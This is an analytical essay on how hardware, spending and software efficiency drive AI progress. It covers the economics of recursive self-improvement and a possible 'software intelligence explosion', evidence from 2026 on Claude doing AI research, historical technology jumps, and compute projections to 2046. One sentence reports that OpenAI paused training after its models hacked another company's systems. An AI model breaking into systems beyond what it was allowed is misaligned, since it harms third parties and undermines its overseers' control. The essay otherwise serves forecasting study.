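Byrnes works through one case in which the dollar cost is known. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since released nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s and costs about $73, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes tentatively splits it like this:

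| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular chips | 2.5 times | 14% |
| Better data | 8 times | 33% |

He chose the factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they aren't measurements. The hardware factor comes from an estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. That seems too low given the actual chips and prices. The old run took 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and the new one takes 24 at about $3. The lower hourly price alone gives a factor of 2.6. For hardware to contribute only sixfold, an H100 would have to be just 2.3 times as fast as a TPU v3.

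The TPU v3 dates from 2018 and the H100 from 2022. Rahman estimated that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated 62%. Over four years, those rates give a factor of 3.4 to 6.9. Hardware would then have made training about 9 to 18 times cheaper, which is 34% to 45% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That leaves a factor of 33 to 67 for algorithms, optimisation and data together.

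Optimisation is the hardest part to assign to hardware or software, because it adapts software to a particular chip. Byrnes mentions FlashAttention, a program that rearranges one step of a Transformer's computation to move less data to and from memory. It made some training runs three times as fast without reducing the FLOP they needed. Such gains run out as a program nears the chip's peak speed, but each new chip gives engineers more to optimise, so this kind of software progress depends on hardware continuing to change.

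### The price of running a model

Running a trained model has become cheaper too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using models that offered the best value at the time. They calculated each model's price by multiplying the tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on AIME, a mathematics competition.

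Part of the fall in price came from competition. To exclude that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and sell access to, so providers can't charge much more than their costs. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.43 a year, which leaves a little over threefold for software. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied 21% of the total fall in price on the science questions and 15% on the mathematics.

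The threefold figure matches the best-known estimate for training, but this is probably a coincidence. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to the distillation of large models into small ones. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only those offering the best value, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, a smaller fall than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

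The price of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks and on a programming test rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Adjusting for higher prices removes about half of the improvement among the best-value models on the science questions, but much less on mathematics and programming. At least some of the apparent improvement in software therefore comes from using more computation for each question.

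### How much credit hardware deserves

The cost of leading training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, and better chips multiply the compute each dollar buys by 1.43 a year. Hardware's share of the growth in effective compute depends on which estimate of software progress is right. The table divides this growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Software gain per year | Software | More chips | Better chips |
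|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| 3 times | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| 10 times | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| 50 times | 71% | 23% | 6% |

Better chips have the smallest share in every row. Either more chips or software has the largest, but the data aren't enough to determine which.

Even perfect data wouldn't settle how to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms if new algorithms help mainly at large scale. In the earlier example of the LSTM and the Transformer, a developer starts with an LSTM and 8 units of compute, and ends with a Transformer and 21,000 units. The result matches that of an LSTM with 8 million units, so effective compute has grown a millionfold. If the developer changes the algorithm first, the Transformer makes the original 8 units about 18 times as effective and the extra compute accounts for the rest of the growth, so hardware gets 79% of the credit. If the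 developer adds the compute first, changing the algorithm multiplies effective compute by 380, and hardware gets 57% of the credit.

Measured software progress also depends on the choice of baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient. Both descriptions are correct, but only the comparison with LSTMs suggests continuing software progress.

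For forecasting the next twenty years, it is more useful to ask how fast software would improve if training runs stayed the same size. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 31% a year, and Patel and Han's small models improved by 57% a year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by 49% a year. At a fixed scale, software and chips seem to have improved at roughly similar rates, much as they did in chess and mixed-integer programming.

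Both software figures come from very small models, and the gains may be larger in large ones. According to Epoch AI's essay, models improved in the year before it was published without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. The essay attributes the improvement to better data. Reinforcement learning has also become a source of improvement, which neither experiment covers.

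Developers may need large runs to find good algorithms as well as to benefit from them. The flaw in Kaplan's rule did little harm in small runs, and Byrnes suggests that this is partly why nobody corrected it for two years. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. A researcher limited to small experiments would discard some of the best ideas and keep some that don't work.

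## Whether automated research would make software progress fast

Automated researchers would also need large runs to test some ideas, but a developer could have far more automated researchers than it could ever hire human ones. Better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and they would improve the software further. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this loop could plausibly cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster without any new chips.

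People often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, points out in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they use the term in very different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats AI doing all the research and progress accelerating as separate events, though some people assume the first must cause the second. It separates them because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose fast enough.

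### The loop in numbers

Work on this question generally starts from a standard economic model of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it in roughly this form:

**gain in efficiency per year = constant × efficiency^φ × (research effort)^λ**

If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The other exponent, λ, is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Together they give the returns parameter:

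**r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)**

If we ignore duplicated work, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the chips can run twice as many of them whenever efficiency doubles. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers take twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

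| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite after about nine years. That can't happen, so at some point r must fall or software must reach a limit. With r at 0.7, growth slows, but efficiency still doubles about seven times in twenty years, a 128-fold gain.

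The first doubling could also take much less than a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the initial jump in speed separately, and also models how far software is from its limits. If AI suddenly multiplied the research workforce by a hundred, progress could be very fast for a while even if r were below 1.

### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

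When software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. A faster estimate of past software progress raises r, because the same research must have produced more. The table shows how much r depends on this estimate.

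| Software gain per year | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (leading models, initial training only) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Both columns are realistic. Staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes to research.

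Other published estimates don't settle it either. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues that found r could be above 1, though its evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Davidson and Houlden say their paper, like Eth and Davidson's, draws heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models.

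The rows with higher values of r are probably too optimistic for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, because they include gains that depend on larger training runs. The top row, where r is well below 1, may be too pessimistic, since it leaves out most of what developers do after initial training. But it comes closer to measuring how much software would improve without more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that algorithms benefit large runs most only because developers have been scaling up. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that improve results at a fixed size. If chips became scarce, they would start looking, and might find more than we would expect from past progress.

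### Whether researchers can replace chips

Research needs experiments as well as ideas. Epoch AI has estimated that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

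How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computation start out equally important, and a developer increases labour a thousandfold without adding chips. Research effort grows about 270-fold if the elasticity is 2 and 32-fold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and adding even more researchers would barely increase it further.

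Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. If that share were a third, roughly what Cottier and colleagues estimated as the share of salaries in model development costs, r would have to exceed 3. If the elasticity is below 1, there would be no explosion unless progress could already accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, a possibility Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

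They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If firms responded by using much more computation per employee, then computation and employees are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

Then they measured research computation by how many experiments it allowed at nearly the size of the firm's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

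We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially doubtful, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments never changes.

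Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they could choose more carefully what to test or learn more from small runs. If they could reliably predict large-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many experiments with the same chips. That would be a one-time gain, so to keep avoiding the limit, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones.

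### Work that still needs people

A shortage of human labour could slow progress long before AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that depend on each other, some of which only humans can do. More efficient software lets a developer run more AI researchers, but they still can't do those tasks. Only more capable software reduces the number of tasks that need humans. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so all it describes is when AI can replace human labour.

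People at Anthropic already can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential, with more repetition and waste as developers add agents and computation.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two processes each take half of the computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total falls by only about half, because the other process still uses the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test, and growth then slows until the rest improves.

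### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

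*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic sells Claude and has called for the industry to slow down, so a high figure helps both its sales and its argument for regulation.

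Even if the index is accurate, it measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If those tasks had taken 26% of the total time and Claude now did them instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would speed it up further, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests its researchers find AI useful, although OpenAI also sells such assistance. The growth also means research effort has recently increased faster than the older estimates of r assume. If software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than those estimates.

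*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses figures like these to test whether the loop can sustain itself. Two of its nine economists work at METR, which also supported it financially, and Whitfill and Wu are among the nine. The economists measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that requires about 15% more research effort, so progress accelerates only if a model one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

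The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point of AI improvement. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. By the time of the model they were using, AI had improved by roughly 16 points since early 2025, when it had no clear benefit. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

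This result depends heavily on r. If software had improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The 9% figure would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though METR's survey results would still be too low. The effect of each point on productivity is also probably increasing, so even a correct calculation for 2025 and 2026 might not hold in 2028.

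All this evidence relies on what companies choose to publish. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of an Anthropic report, METR warns that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. It also thinks research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting and warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as possible but not inevitable.

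### Chip design and chip factories

AI could also do research on chips, where the returns look much better by the same measure. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over 45 years in which transistor density doubled about 22 times. That gives an r of more than 5, well above any plausible estimate for leading AI models.

But each step takes far longer than changing software. If two years of data-centre construction followed two to three years of chip development, there would be time for only about four rounds by 2046. Cutting chip development to six months would allow eight. Firms overlap the steps, but they still have to manufacture and install the chips before anyone can use them for more research.

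Physical limits also restrict how far the loop can continue. Automated design could bring present transistors to their energy limit sooner or help develop a new kind of hardware, but a high r estimated from fifty years of shrinking transistors is weak evidence about progress once they reach that limit.

Making more chips depends on factories, power and public consent as well as research. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Safety problems can also interrupt automated research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems.

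The software and hardware loops can reinforce each other, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, even if each is below 1. The software loop has a strength of about 0.6, based on 9% per point against a threshold of 15%. Investment in chips and data would have to supply the other 0.4, and progress would then accelerate only as fast as companies could build.

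Software alone would determine the pace of progress only if r stayed above 1 without larger training runs, small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, and AI could do nearly all the research, including judging which results to trust. There is not yet good evidence for any of these conditions. A burst of software progress lasting a few years would require much less, and seems more likely than an explosion that continues without new chips. The clearest sign of a lasting change would be faster improvement in models trained with a fixed amount of computation, since growing computing budgets could not explain it.

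## What earlier technology shifts suggest about pace

A software explosion or a new kind of chip would sharply change the rate of progress. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often such sharp changes happen, how far to trust a steady trend, and how long a new technology takes to change the economy.

### How often progress jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, including ship sizes, explosives and chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 would take 100 years, so a new machine that reaches 800 today is 95 years early.

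The group called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if the new point clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events met both conditions.

| Event | What it improved | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
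| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
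| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because a technology improved unnoticed until it passed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone who had tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this jump.

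Other jumps came from people pursuing a feature that few customers wanted. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nobody seems to have built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, but its shells were small and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

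We can't use these counts directly to estimate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was deliberately looking for jumps, so the sample probably contains too many. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean a 2% chance of a jump in twenty years. But that average includes long stretches of early history with few records, and most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the modern rate could be higher than 2% even though the sample probably overstates how often jumps happen.

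Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a jump to four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years.

Measuring jumps in years of prior progress also makes them rare in any field that already improves quickly. If the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 49% a year, a ten-year jump would be a sudden 54-fold improvement. A hundred-year jump would be a factor of about 10¹⁷, far beyond the physical limits of present transistors. A change of hardware can therefore transform machine learning without counting as a jump. The move to graphics processors made training 12 to 72 times faster, but that equals only four to seven years of progress at the rate of 78% a year that computing sustained before it slowed down.

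Changes in the rate of progress may matter more than jumps. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductors appeared, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43.

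Over twenty years, a lasting change in the rate of improvement matters far more than a modest one-time jump. If chips' price-performance grew 40% a year instead of 20%, it would be 22 times higher after twenty years than at the slower rate. A new kind of hardware that tripled price-performance once and then improved at the old rate would leave it only three times higher.

### Does time or production make things cheaper?

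Moore's law treats improvement as a function of time. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

**cost = constant × (total made so far)^(−w)**

If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things, so progress depends on how much they make rather than how much time passes.

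In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given date, then compared its forecasts with what happened afterward. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A third model combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison.

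The two laws perform alike because production of most technologies grows exponentially. Suppose the total number of chips made doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls 20% every two years, as it would if cost depended only on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

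Forecasts based on time and those based on cumulative production would differ greatly if production stopped growing. In the same example, another twenty years of exponential growth in production would make chips about nine times cheaper. If factories instead made the same number of chips every year, cumulative production would grow only seven- or eightfold, or nearly three doublings, and the cost would only about halve. A trend in time would still predict the ninefold fall.

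Anyone who expects AI chips to keep improving at the old rate if spending levels off is relying on Moore's version of the law. The historical data can't show which version is right, because Nagy and colleagues had few cases in which yearly production fell significantly. Lower prices can also increase production, since cheaper products sell more. The actual rate of improvement would probably fall between the two forecasts, because chip makers learn partly from production and partly from research.

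### How wrong a twenty-year forecast can be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the errors in such forecasts grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk: each year it moves by an average amount, plus a random shock that does not fade away. In the simplest version of their model:

**mean squared error ∝ years ahead + (years ahead)² ÷ years of data**

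The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the second from error in the estimated average rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For a twenty-year forecast based on five years of data, the first term is 20 and the second is 80. With 37 years of data, the second term falls to about 11.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies. It predicted the size of the errors well once they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. At the longest horizons, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast.

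In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year for 37 years. Extending that trend for another twenty years would make transistors about 22,000 times cheaper. By their formula, such a forecast has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of six in either direction.

A factor of six is probably too small for AI chips. Transistor costs were unusually steady for a technology that improved so fast, and few recent data series are as long. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error for transistors is a factor of four with 37 years of data and a factor of 30 with five years. Epoch AI's series on the price-performance of AI chips covers only three years.

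Computing has already produced a much larger forecasting error. Someone in 2006 who extended Nordhaus's last rate to 2022 would have expected about 270 times as much improvement as graphics chips achieved. Nordhaus's rate comes from a different kind of machine, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts for the effect of past breaks in trend on the average technology, but the end of Dennard scaling was a much bigger break than average.

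Their sample may also be too favourable. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Dropping them makes sense for studying how technologies improve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will stop improving.

A long trend can continue after any one method stops improving. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetics, describes the steady exponential growth of computing as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. Brian Chau argues that machine learning must follow an S-curve, but this may be true of each method without being true of the whole field. For the field to keep improving steadily, each new curve has to start before the last one flattens, which isn't guaranteed.

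It is also hard to tell which innovation will start the next curve. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies, probably because it concentrated on new science. Integrated circuits, meanwhile, improved rapidly for decades. This is a reason to be cautious about any particular successor to the GPU.

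### Solar cells and aircraft

Solar cells show how much steady improvement can do. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of enough solar cells to produce one watt in full sunlight fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is a 2,330-fold fall in 57 years, or about 13% a year. The fall was uneven, and prices rose for a time in the 2000s as materials became more expensive. Few people would call the average rate since 1980, about 10% a year, revolutionary.

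The effect was large because the alternatives hardly improved. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear power became two or three times as expensive over several decades. If one technology costs three times as much as its rival but gets 10% cheaper every year, it catches up in ten or eleven years. Buyers may then switch quickly, even though the technology has improved only gradually. AI systems could replace other ways of doing a job in the same way, without a new kind of chip or a breakthrough in algorithms.

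Even for solar power, the forecast range was wide. Nagy and colleagues expected solar electricity for homes to cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, but allowed for anything from 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time, so they could not rule out that solar would still be more expensive than coal.

Growth in aircraft speed accelerated and then stopped. In the data AI Impacts collected, the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it by a wide margin in 1956. After that it rose by 129 miles per hour each year. The record for jet aircraft has not changed since 1976, though fifty more years at that pace would have added nearly 6,500 miles per hour.

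Passengers gained even less. Jet airliners have cruised slightly below the speed of sound since the late 1950s. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel per passenger, and its noise kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, but too few passengers would pay for the speed.

Machine learning could reach a similar point. The price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen several-fold a year, while the price of running the best model has risen. If most customers decide a cheap model is good enough, developers will have less reason to pay for much larger training runs, and the best models could improve more slowly while AI keeps getting cheaper. The comparison with airliners is weaker if better models can do new kinds of work, since a faster airliner only does the same job in less time.

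### Forty years to electrify a factory

The electric motor's history in American factories shows how long a working technology can take to change the economy. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery. Their share passed 50% around 1919 and reached 78% in 1929. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

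In factories, a steam engine used to turn a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to every machine. When owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The shafts still had to turn all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could still stop a whole room.

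Factories next gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Many did not put a separate motor on each machine until the 1920s. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

Suitable motors had existed for decades by then. About 250 motors of 0.5 to 15 horsepower were running in American cities by late 1886. But *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that it seldom paid to scrap a working factory built for shafts and belts. Electricity from large power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

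Productivity growth sped up after the reorganisation rather than after the invention. In manufacturing, output for a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In that last decade, 13 of 14 major industry groups improved faster than in the previous one.

Electricity and rising wages both contributed to the surge. Wages rose 50% to 70% in ten years, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended, and employers had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other. We therefore can't assume that every general technology will eventually produce a similar surge.

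### Capability and use

Electrification suggests that AI could spread slowly through the economy even if the technology improves quickly. Firms may have to reorganise work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and higher benchmark scores don't speed up any of this. Many firms may first use AI as mill owners used the electric motor, replacing one part of an old process and leaving the rest unchanged.

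In some ways, AI is easier to adopt than the electric motor was. A firm can start using a model over the internet without replacing its buildings or machines, and an improved model can reach every customer on the day of its release. Sales have grown quickly as a result. Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold in five months, whereas electric motors took about two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half.

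But revenue measures how much customers buy, not how far they have reorganised their work. AI agents still fail on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and even at Anthropic, Claude leads only about a quarter of research and development work. Customers can adopt a technology quickly while reorganising slowly, as factories did when they bought electric motors but kept the line shafts from their steam engines.

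Adoption affects the pace of machine learning mainly because revenue from customers pays for chips. Power companies could sell electricity to factories long before those factories were well designed for it, and AI companies can similarly earn a lot from customers who have not reorganised their work around AI. Those earnings might support growth for several years, but slow reorganisation could then limit spending before chip factories or power plants do.

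### Which histories resemble machine learning

Electricity is the closest match to machine learning in breadth of use. David and Wright cite four criteria for a "general-purpose technology": it has plenty of room to improve, has many uses, fits into many products and processes, and works well with other technologies. Machine learning seems to meet all four. But David and Wright worry that lists of such technologies have become too long, so meeting the criteria may be weak evidence about speed. Sceptics have argued that even electrification and computerisation have little in common, but David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, disputes this.

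Nothing in the three histories spreads like software. Factories each needed their own motors, as roofs do solar panels. Electrification is therefore a poor guide to how fast software improvements reach developers, but a better one to how fast ordinary firms change. Solar cells are more like AI chips, because manufacturers have to make each one and production has grown exponentially.

Another difference is that staff numbers at leading AI developers have recently grown much faster than the research effort behind Moore's law did. While that growth lasts, AI should therefore progress faster than most of the technologies in these studies. It can't last twenty years, and once it ends, the older records may become a better guide.

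These records support a default forecast that improvement will continue, at a rate that changes at least once before 2046. In Nordhaus's data on computing, the rate changed every decade or so. A large, sudden jump in price-performance is unlikely, but new hardware or flat spending could still change the rate. The default is weak because people mostly keep records of technologies that succeed, and because the largest break in the record of computing was far outside the normal range of error. It is weakest for automated research, since none of these technologies could do research on itself.

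## Adding up the trends to 2046

A fair comparison of hardware change with continuing improvement has to compound the growth rates over all twenty years. The three projections below run from 2026 to 2046 and change one factor at a time. They show where certain growth rates would lead and are not predictions.

All three assume that the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year until 2030 and then grows 5% a year. The cost therefore grows 150-fold in the first four years and 2.2-fold in the next sixteen, or about 330-fold by 2046.

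In the steady case, price-performance grows 37% a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for recent chips. Software efficiency grows 30% a year, roughly the rate in small models of a fixed size. The new-hardware case matches the steady case until 2036, when a new kind of chip takes over and price-performance begins to double every year. The fast-software case has the same price-performance growth as the steady case, but software efficiency triples every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives that rate for recent training methods and data.

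The percentages in the table are shares of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| | Steady case | New-hardware case | Fast-software case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 330 times (33%) | 330 times (27%) | 330 times (17%) |
| Price-performance | 540 times (36%) | 24,000 times (48%) | 540 times (18%) |
| Software efficiency | 190 times (30%) | 190 times (25%) | 3.5 billion times (65%) |
| **Effective compute** | **3 × 10⁷ times** | **1.5 × 10⁹ times** | **6 × 10¹⁴ times** |

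In the steady case, effective compute grows about 1,500-fold by 2030. On a logarithmic scale, that is 42% of the total growth to 2046, in the first fifth of the period. The yearly growth factor then falls from 6.2 to 1.9. In the new-hardware case, it rises again after 2036, but only to 2.7, so even chips that double in value every year would not restore the pace of the late 2020s.

The new hardware makes the 2046 total 44 times larger, but the steady case's 2046 total arrives only about four years sooner, in 2042. The steady case's total would also be about 44 times larger if software improved 57% a year, as it did in Patel and Han's small models, instead of 30%.

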